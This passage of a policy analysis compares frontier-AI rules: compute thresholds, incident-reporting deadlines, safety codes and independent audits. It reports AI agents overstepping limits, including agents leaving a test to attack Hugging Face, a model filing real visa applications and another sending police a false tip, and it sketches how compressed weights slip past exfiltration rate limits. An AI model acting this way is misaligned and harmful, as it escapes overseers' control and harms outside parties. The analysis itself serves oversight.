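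Another reply is that new dangers will usually appear first in the largest models. If regulators examine those closely, they will know what to look for by the time smaller developers catch up. This is plausible for general-purpose models, and at the efficiency rates above it would give regulators one to two and a half years' warning. But the warning helps only if somebody has the power to extend the rules to smaller models.

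Treating compute as a filter does not answer every objection. Models below the threshold get no close scrutiny, so the filter can catch many harmless models but must not miss many dangerous ones. The decline in the compute needed to train a dangerous model is therefore a more serious problem than the prospect of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP.

### Comparing the alternatives

Four cases show how the alternatives differ:

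- A large company trains a video generator with 2×10^26 operations. It has no skill at hacking or biology.
- A start-up trains an efficient language model with 2×10^25 operations. It is very good at cyberattacks.
- A small laboratory trains a biological model with 10^24 operations. It could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.
- A large company trains a frontier model with 3×10^26 operations and keeps it for its own staff.

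The table compares a fixed threshold of 10^26 with three substitutes. The relative threshold covers models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run, which currently means anything above 5×10^25. The company trigger applies when a company spends $1 billion on AI over three years. This is the amount in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, but the trigger leaves out the bill's compute test.

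| Case | Fixed threshold | Capability test | Relative threshold | Company trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video generator | Covered | Not covered | Covered for now | Covered |
| Efficient language model | Not covered | Covered after testing | Not covered | Not covered |
| Biological model | Not covered | Covered if the test includes biology | Not covered | Not covered |
| Model kept in-house | Covered | Covered if the company tests it and reports the result | Covered | Covered |

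Capability tests measure danger most directly, and they classify the first three cases correctly, but they are also the slowest measure. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer knows its test results only after development, so a rule triggered by them cannot easily require precautions during training. The law also has to specify who must take the test. If it leaves this to companies, the start-up and the small laboratory may never find out that their models are dangerous, or may prefer not to. The California Report warns of this problem, citing New York, where companies decided for themselves whether an earlier AI rule applied to them and many produced nothing to show compliance.

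Regulators would also have to agree on which tests to trust. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend testing models in tiers and reserving the costly safety evaluations for those that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. This would limit costs, but someone would still have to run the cheaper tests on a wider group of models.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run mostly keeps the number of covered models from rising. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, it covers 14 to 16 new models every year, even as training runs grow. They suggest that a regulator could fix the threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of each period, so that developers would know whether their models were covered. But the regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which the developer may keep secret.

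The larger drawback is that a model can leave the regulated group without becoming any safer. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a model that matched the largest at its release will fall more than a factor of ten behind, and so out of the group, about 17 months later. Ending its regulation then makes sense if the purpose is to watch for unknown dangers at the frontier, but much less sense if the model can help build a weapon, unless society's defences have improved in the meantime.

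In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating large developers as organisations, with a trigger such as a company's spending on AI research and development. This works well for models kept in-house. It also avoids many legal arguments about what counts as training, since spending on synthetic data, reinforcement learning and experiments all goes into the same budget.

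Bommasani and colleagues are wary of company-based triggers, mainly generic ones such as staff numbers. By that measure, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small, while a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI would be covered. Counting only AI spending avoids this mistake. But the report's other example, the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows that a small developer can build a highly influential model, which is a problem for any test of size. The start-up and the biology laboratory in the table also escape such a test because they are small.

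The number of users is another possible measure. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure it, and gives bias as an example of a harm that matters more when many people use a model. Annex XIII already includes a figure of 10,000 registered business users. The measure is little help with weapons, because one user may be enough to cause a catastrophe, or with the in-house model, which has no outside users.

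Combining measures can widen or narrow coverage, depending on how the law joins them. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers cover only companies that meet both a compute test and a financial test, so a blind spot in either measure can leave a company out. In the EU, the Commission can fill gaps in the compute threshold by designating models itself.

On these four cases, the most promising combination would use compute or AI spending to decide who must run basic tests, and the test results to decide who must take expensive precautions. For language models, the compute threshold for basic tests could be as low as 10^25, which would cover the efficient start-up. Biological models would need a separate, lower threshold. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 77 models above 10^25 at the end of 2026, compared with 24 above 10^26. That seems manageable if most of the additional models need only one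 inexpensive round of tests, but not if each has to meet the EU's full systemic-risk duties.

### Who can move the thresholds

The European Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as a statutory duty to update the thresholds when necessary. Article 51(3) of the AI Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of why a change might be needed. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

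The FRONTIER Act would let an American official raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. This would protect small developers from a sudden expansion of the law, but it would also prevent the official from responding to efficiency gains. If training efficiency triples each year, abilities that take 10^26 operations in December 2026 would take 10^25 by early 2029, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover models that reach them with less compute.

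In Europe, much of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 in mid-2025, the number of models above it on Epoch AI's list would have fallen from 33 to two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4×10^25, would have been below it. Claude Opus 4's place above it is uncertain, because Epoch AI thinks the model's figure could be anywhere from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26.

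The Commission's research arm, the Joint Research Centre, published six outside studies in October 2025. Their subjects include compute thresholds, safety benchmarks, the number of users and the classification of models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The collection includes Erben and colleagues' proposal for regular reviews. The Joint Research Centre (2025) expects the findings to inform policy under the Act, but they do not bind the Commission.

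*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that, by February 2026, an internal Commission note had listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but given low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission thus seemed more willing to reconsider the number than to develop the other measures that would reduce its reliance on compute. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. No change appears to have followed, and the threshold was still 10^25 when the Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026.

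## Reporting and disclosure duties

The lightest duties on a developer above a compute threshold are to provide information. Four such duties require the developer to inform different people at different points in a model's life, though politicians and companies often call them all "transparency".

| Duty | Who receives the information | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training notice | A regulator | A company plans or has started a run above the threshold | Before or during training |
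| Public model report | Anyone who reads it | What a finished model is for and how its developer assessed the risks | At release |
| Incident report | A regulator, and sometimes the police | Something has gone wrong with a model | Within hours or days of discovery |
| Answer to an information request | The regulator that asked | Whatever the regulator chose to ask about | By the deadline in the request |

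A law can impose some of these duties and leave out others. President Biden's October 2023 order required notice of training runs but no public reports. The FRONTIER Act would require public reports and incident reports but no notice of training runs.

### Notice of a training run

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 created the first federal duty to report training runs. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from companies for national defence. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their current and planned training, their security, and who held the model's parameters. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

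After a pilot survey, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the department if it was carrying out a run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The imagined developer with the 140-day run would normally have given notice before the run began and answered detailed questions during it.

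President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the proposed rule. No federal duty to give notice of a training run has replaced it.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model, and to renew it at least once a year. The statement would give the company's offices and contacts and, for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. A developer operating without one would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. The Commerce Department would therefore know which large companies were working on frontier models and who owned those companies, but not when the next training run would start or how big it would be.

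The EU's two-week notice does concern a particular model. At a steady pace, the imagined run of 3×10^26 FLOP would pass the 10^25 threshold on its fifth day, so the notice would be due no later than about day 19. In practice, a company that has reserved 100,000 chips knows much earlier that it will cross the threshold. If the developer intends to sell the model in Europe, the European Commission could therefore hear about it four months before training ends.

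### Public reports on finished models

A public report lets customers, researchers and rival companies see what a developer claims about its model. The House bill would require developers to publish one before or when they deploy a model, and again after a substantial modification. The report would include product information, such as the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It would also cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders took part. California's SB 53 already requires a similar report.

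The risk section of the federal report may be empty for small developers, because the bill refers to assessments made under the developer's safety framework and companies in the lowest tier need not have one. The laboratory with $8 billion in spending and no revenue could therefore publish a list of languages and uses and say little about whether its model can help with a cyberattack. SB 53 makes the same distinction explicit by requiring the risk information only from large developers.

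A developer could black out passages of its published report to protect trade secrets, its defences or national security. It would have to explain each redaction and send the complete version to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If it supplied the model to a customer under a security-related confidentiality agreement, it could delay publication, but the Under Secretary would still get the report on time. The bill forbids knowingly false statements, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Auditors would judge whether the precautions described in a report are adequate.

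For models that only its own staff use, a large developer would instead send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the risks, normally every three months. SB 53 requires large developers to send much the same summary to California's Office of Emergency Services.

European law requires less public disclosure. A provider must publish a summary of its training material, but information about systemic risks goes mainly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Companies can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments, or they can meet the legal duties in another way.

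### Incident reports

Incident reports have the shortest deadlines, and the laws differ most in how they define an incident. The table lists the main rules, with two federal bills for comparison.

| Law or bill | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
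| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another public authority | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
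| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under Secretary of Commerce; for the 24-hour report, police | $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | $2 million a day |

The July bill would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties, and Rep. Trahan's office lists Illinois SB 315 and the California and New York acts among its targets. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's November outline would instead let more protective state laws stand. California's 15-day limit would presumably not count as more protective than a federal limit of 72 hours.

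In Europe, a serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The code gives companies two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

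California and the House bill use almost the same list of four incidents: interference with a model's parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and deception by a model to get around its developer's controls. In California, theft of the parameters or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The House bill drops that condition. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, points out that three of the bill's four incidents must therefore be reported even if they cause no harm. It also says the sponsors cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in their June draft to 72 hours.

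The difference matters because a regulator might learn something before a disaster from a model that escapes a test environment and hurts nobody. Developers would have to report the escape to California only if the model had also deceived them in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The House bill's weakness is that it never defines "loss of control". If an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, ignored an instruction and deleted someone's file, one company might report a loss of control while another might treat it as a software bug.

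In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, with a definition that could help. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but not those in which an outsider tricked the agent with hidden instructions.

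Hoefer gives the example of a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. This looks like a control incident under the agencies' definition. It almost certainly requires no report under SB 53, and lawyers could argue either way under the House bill.

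The agencies also define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can report near misses to the three agencies but do not have to. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force created in October, has gone further, saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but no statute sets a deadline or a fine for this demand.

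The House bill as introduced contains no duty to report near misses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's revision would widen the duty to report incidents. The revision would also require disclosures and audits when a developer has AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. A wider duty could cover near misses, but the term would need a careful definition. If it included every blocked attempt by an agent to open a forbidden file, the Under Secretary might receive thousands of reports a week and read few of them.

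Recursive self-improvement is hard to report as an incident. A company can usually date a break-in, but its research staff may hand over work to AI gradually over a year, with no clear day to start counting toward a 72-hour deadline. Regular disclosure of how much of the work the systems do would suit this better. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a separate bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would instead make the capability itself reportable. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days to report evidence that a model can by itself speed up the development of more powerful systems. The Commerce Department would then have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours. The bill would apply to models that the department designates by capability.

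### Answers to a regulator's questions

An information request lets the regulator decide what a developer must disclose, which is useful when a published report is vague or a company has published nothing. For the other three duties, the legislature decides this in advance.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. A legal note on Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right, since his firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models and 29 August was a Saturday. The office may also have sent the requests in batches.

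One set of questions covered safety and security: how providers protect their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how providers monitor them once they are on sale. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. These companies were asked for the summaries and for an explanation of how they comply with copyright law. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

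The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may have misled some recipients. Mondaq explains that, for certain AI products, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it replies with false information. For general-purpose models, however, ignoring a request can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale in the EU.

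As of 4 December, the requests do not appear to have led to any publicly known fine, formal evaluation or restriction. Three months is short for a case of this kind, so their absence is weak evidence either way. The copyright requests still show why the power is useful, because the office could write to companies that had neither published what the law required nor come forward to discuss it.

### Two incidents as tests

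AI agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It made this public the next day.

The second incident involved an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned in August that its systems had accessed the portal, and it told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

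The table applies each deadline to both events as though every law and bill had been in force. It counts each deadline from 20 July for Hugging Face and from 31 August for Medicare. The Medicare date gives OpenAI the latest deadline it could have had.

| Law or bill | Hugging Face report due | Medicare report due, at the latest | Would the event count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | 3 September | Hugging Face probably, as loss of control; Medicare possibly |
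| New York RAISE Act | 23 July | 3 September | Uncertain |
| EU AI Act, with the code's limit for cybersecurity breaches | 25 July | 5 September | Uncertain for both |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 27 July | 7 September | Possibly, if the Commerce Department had designated the model |
| California SB 53 | 4 August | 15 September | Probably not, because neither event is known to have injured anyone |
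| AI Kill Switch Act | 4 August | 15 September | Hugging Face probably not, because the attack began in a test; Medicare unclear |

The House bill applies most clearly to the Hugging Face attack. The agents were supposed to stay inside a test, so attacking another company's systems looks like a loss of control. The bill's loss-of-control trigger, unlike the Kill Switch Act, has no exception for testing. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were following its instructions, since Broadband Breakfast quotes the company as saying that the test prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation. But OpenAI presumably had not told them to attack Hugging Face.

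OpenAI's public statement on 21 July came two days before the House bill's deadline, so the bill would not have brought the news out sooner. It would, however, have required a report to the government explaining why the event was serious and whether it involved internal use, so the government would not have had to rely on OpenAI's willingness to speak. The deadline was arguably earlier, because it is counted from when a developer has "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If OpenAI had such facts when Hugging Face went public on 16 July, its report would have been due on 19 July.

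Only the California and EU duties were in force that month. SB 53 probably required nothing, unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. The EU duties depend on whether the Act covered the unreleased model and whether the attack caused one of the listed harms. A break-in at a major software platform fits the code's category of cybersecurity breaches more easily than the Act's definition. The AI Office also could not fine OpenAI until 2 August.

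In the Medicare case, OpenAI learned of the access sometime in August and told Australia on 10 September. A 72-hour limit would have required it to report to the Commerce Department at least a week earlier, assuming the event counted as reportable. Under a 15-day limit, a report on 10 September would have been on time if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

But neither the two American laws nor the House bill would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The reports they require go to officials in Washington, Sacramento or New York. The House bill's 24-hour report could in principle go to a foreign police force with jurisdiction, but only if someone's life or physical safety were in immediate danger. SB 53 lets California pass reports to the federal government and to state agencies, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, and exempts the reports from public-records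 requests. If an American model entered another country's health portal, that country would have to rely on one of these offices to pass on the news. A duty to notify the affected organisation directly would solve this, and it would have helped Hugging Face too.

Reporting deadlines that run from discovery also favour companies that are slow to notice incidents. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and informed the police in early October. Even a 72-hour limit would not have shortened the first two months of that delay. A legislature could address this by requiring developers to keep logs and check them at set intervals, but that would go beyond reporting and set a standard of conduct.

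### From reports to standards

Reporting informs a government but does not make the model safer. OpenAI could have met every deadline in the table and run the same test again the following week with the same weak barriers. The prospect of a damaging report may make a company more careful, but it may also make the company slower to investigate. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam seems to have recognized the limits of reporting. After the Hugging Face attack, he asked for new language on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside its test environment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

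Hoefer replies that reports make good standards possible. A collection of incidents is harder to dismiss than one strange event, and it can show which controls fail repeatedly, which precautions catch those failures, and which alarming test results rarely lead to harm. Evaluators then know what behaviour to test for, and standards bodies have evidence about what works. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than accidents and provide evidence without anyone being hurt. Without such a record, a regulator writing containment rules would be guessing which barriers agents get through.

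Incident reporting depends on companies being candid, but a full report may show what engineers knew and when, which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use against the company. Hoefer cites work by GovAI, a research organisation, that recommends covering near misses and finding ways to encourage early, honest reports. Moran's bill helps a little by letting companies file a first report in good faith and complete it later. Confidentiality also encourages candour, but it leaves outside researchers with very little to study. Under the House bill, the public would see only anonymised totals, in a yearly report to Congress starting in January 2028.

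Someone must also have the power to act on the reports. Under the House bill, the Under Secretary who receives them would also set minimum requirements for large developers' safety frameworks and review those requirements at least once a year. The Under Secretary could therefore respond to a pattern of escapes from test environments with a binding rule within about a year. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53 but has no comparable power, so the legislature would have to act on the same pattern there.

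## Safety standards and independent audits

An official who wants to turn a pattern of incidents into a binding rule has to decide what to require of developers. A process standard requires a developer to follow a documented procedure, a design standard requires it to use a particular safeguard, and a performance standard requires it to keep risk below a set level by whatever means it chooses.

### Three ways to protect the same file

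A thief who copies a trained model's weights (its parameters) can run the model without any of the developer's restrictions.

| Type of standard | What the developer must do | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Write a security plan, put a named executive in charge of it, review it every year and follow it | The plan, the records of its review and the access logs |
| Design | Encrypt the weights, keep the keys in tamper-resistant hardware and limit how fast data can leave the servers | Whether each safeguard is in place and working |
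| Performance | Keep the yearly chance of theft by a well-funded criminal group below, say, 1% | Simulated break-ins, past incidents and expert estimates |

A process standard is the easiest to write and to audit, but a developer can faithfully follow a bad plan.

A design standard guarantees a particular defence, but that defence may stop working. The weights of a model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 400 gigabytes. If the standard limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, a thief needs about 46 days to copy them out, which gives the security team time to notice. A thief who first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size needs less than 12 days, even though the developer still complies with the standard.

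A performance standard comes closest to what the regulator wants, but compliance is hard to prove. A company that faces a 10% chance of theft each year has a 59% chance of going five years without one, so a clean record is weak evidence that it meets the standard. The company can hire a team to attempt a break-in, but if that team fails, another might still succeed.

### The EU code of practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, applies to providers of models with systemic risk. It is mostly a process standard. A company that signs it must have a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the European Commission about its model, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The company then assesses the model in several steps.

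The company must first consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks, such as threats to public health, and write scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm. It then estimates the risks by testing the model and modelling the scenarios. It must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

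For each compulsory risk, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its current model has not reached. The imagined developer of the 3×10^26 FLOP model might set its first cyber tier at speeding up a skilled hacker and its second at breaking into a defended company network unaided.

The company must also forecast in its framework when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. If it expects to reach the second cyber tier between March and December 2027, it should have the stronger security ready by March. Some defences take longer to build than a model takes to train, so a company that waited for the test results could be too late.

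Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, the company commits not to go ahead until it has reduced it, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or restricting who can use the model. The company sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time it puts the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report.

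Security for model weights combines the three types of standard. The company sets a performance goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop, who must include outside criminals and its own insiders. An appendix lists safeguards, including strong encryption and a register of every device that holds the weights, but the company may substitute others that achieve the same objectives.

The weak point is that the developer writes its own tiers and decides what risk is acceptable. A developer that sets its tiers high will seldom reach them. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines, but it has to find the fault in a document the developer wrote.

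By August 2025, the code's signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still show by other means that it meets its duties under the AI Act. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the code's and explain any gaps, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. Signing does not guarantee compliance, though the Commission may take it into account when setting a fine.

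### The FRONTIER Act's frameworks and audits

The U.S. House of Representatives bill also requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must explain how the company sets risk thresholds, tests models against those thresholds, decides on the models' release and internal use, and secures unpublished weights. The company may revise the framework, but must publish a justification within 30 days if the change is significant. It could therefore weaken an inconvenient commitment, as long as it explained why and still met the minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

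The yearly compliance audit covers whether the company has substantially followed its framework, where and why it departed from the framework, and whether senior staff have the power to enforce it. The auditor must have access to unredacted material, but the developer can forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares this audit to a professor checking that a student has answered the essay question. Judging whether the argument is sound takes much more work, and under the bill only the very largest developers face that kind of scrutiny.

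An independent verification organization (IVO) carries out this scrutiny of these companies continuously, including for models that only their own staff use. The compliance auditor would check whether a company had encrypted its model weights as it promised, while the IVO would judge whether encryption and the other defences were enough to stop the likely thieves.

Under the bill, an IVO reports at least every six months. If it concludes that new information undermines an earlier finding, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. The deadlines below run from the day the developer receives the report.

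| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tells the IVO what it will do | Within 14 days | Within 7 days |
| IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
| Developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary | Within 30 days | Within 21 days |

The Under Secretary receives each report at the same time as the developer, so a company cannot negotiate over the findings before the government sees them. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of each regular report.

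A developer that withholds material an IVO reasonably needs risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the IVO must describe any serious limits on what it could see. The bill is more lenient about the choice of IVO, letting each developer pick its own from those with a licence. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment to check a finding, and the bill's wording seems broad enough to allow the Under Secretary to send in a different IVO.

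The bill is weakest on requiring corrections. An IVO can recommend changes, the developer must say how it will respond, and the IVO must say whether the response is adequate. But the section on verification does not expressly require the developer to make the changes. If an IVO found the weights poorly protected and the developer replied, honestly and on time, that it would do nothing for a year, the developer would appear to have met every duty in that section. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing IVOs, so it may refer to IVOs' failings rather than developers'.

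The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order only if a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. Letting the government order a specific correction by a set date, with a right of appeal, would meet this concern without stopping the whole model.

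Rep. Trahan's revision could change any of these provisions, but until she releases its full text, the July bill is the only version with exact legal wording.

Verification would also start slowly. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. If the first IVO with capacity to take a client received its licence on 1 April 2028, the largest developers would have until 1 April 2029 to hire one, and the first regular report might not arrive until October 2029.

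### Whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk

An IVO has to judge a developer's precautions against the bill's performance standard, which it calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Precautions meet this standard if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The most natural way to do the sum is:

B > p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

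B is the model's expected yearly benefit. Each p is the yearly probability of one kind of catastrophe, and each L is the loss it would cause.

The bill counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in property damage, or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $1 billion loss is an expected loss of $1 million a year, and almost any commercial model is worth more than that. Even a developer with the minimum revenue for the bill's top tier earns about $1.7 billion a year, and its customers presumably gain at least what they pay.

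The table assumes a model with benefits of $2 billion a year and values each death at $13 million, close to the figure that US regulators use.

| Catastrophe | Loss | Expected yearly loss at 1 in 1,000 | Yearly chance above which the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage at the bill's minimum | $1 billion | $1 million | None; it passes even if the loss is certain |
| Attack that kills 50 people | $650 million | $650,000 | None; it passes even if the loss is certain |
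| Pandemic that kills 1 million people | $13 trillion | $13 billion | 1 in 6,500 |
| Pandemic that kills 20 million people | $260 trillion | $260 billion | 1 in 130,000 |

On this reading, a profitable model could cause a billion-dollar disaster every year and still pass. An IVO would probably refuse to approve such a model, and the bill does not force it to use simple multiplication. But if it did, harms near the bill's minimum would hardly affect the result. The result would depend mostly on the estimated chance of disasters thousands of times larger, which nobody has observed and for which there is the least evidence. Two competent IVOs could estimate the chance of a pandemic at 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000, and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

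The test also compares total benefits with total risk, so a developer can pass it without taking cheap precautions. Suppose that a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of the smaller pandemic from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, reducing the expected loss from $1.3 billion a year to $130 million. The model passes without the safeguard, because the $1.3 billion expected loss is less than the $2 billion benefit. The test often used in American negligence law is better, because it compares the cost of a precaution with the harm that precaution can be expected to prevent. Here the safeguard would prevent $1.17 billion of expected harm a year for $10 million, so the company should install it.

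The bill also does not specify the baseline for measuring benefits. If customers could switch to a rival's model that is nearly as good, society would lose much less than $2 billion a year without this one. If the gain were $100 million, a 1-in-130,000 chance of the smaller pandemic would be enough for the model to fail. A model kept in-house has no customers, so any estimate of its benefits would rest mostly on the developer's own forecasts of what it will help to invent.

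There is still a reason to count benefits, since a standard based only on risk might block a model over a tiny chance of misuse even if it could speed up vaccine research. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to make IVOs consider each precaution separately and state the probabilities they assign to the largest harms.

### What an audit can establish

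*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would examine the whole organisation, because a company can cause harm through poor security or careless internal use even if a released model passes every test.

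Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors can rule out deception serious enough to change the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which they regard as the best of current practice, for all frontier AI. They suggest the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. The second level requires more confidential information, relies less on company statements and covers risks across the company. Auditors cannot yet reach the third and fourth levels, for both technical and organisational reasons.

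The FRONTIER Act's requirements for IVOs look closest to the second level. The person who signs an IVO's report must certify that it is accurate and omits nothing material, but at this level an honest auditor could still miss something that a determined company had hidden.

Insiders could help expose such deception, but *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is slightly overstated, since the bill lets any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident. But an employee who knows the company misled its auditor may have no such incident to report.

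The proposal defines access broadly to include the inner workings of models, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive to share.

An update or a new tool may change a model within days of an audit, so Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions are no longer met. They propose periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, automatic monitoring of things that change quickly, and a new review after a major release or incident. The House bill's supplemental reports work similarly, but they depend on the IVO noticing the change.

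The proposal also covers social harms such as addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm, whereas an IVO under the House bill assesses only catastrophic risk. Some of the proposal's many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain business from mandatory audits. But the proposal openly describes what auditors cannot yet do, which would be unusual in a sales pitch.

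### State audit laws

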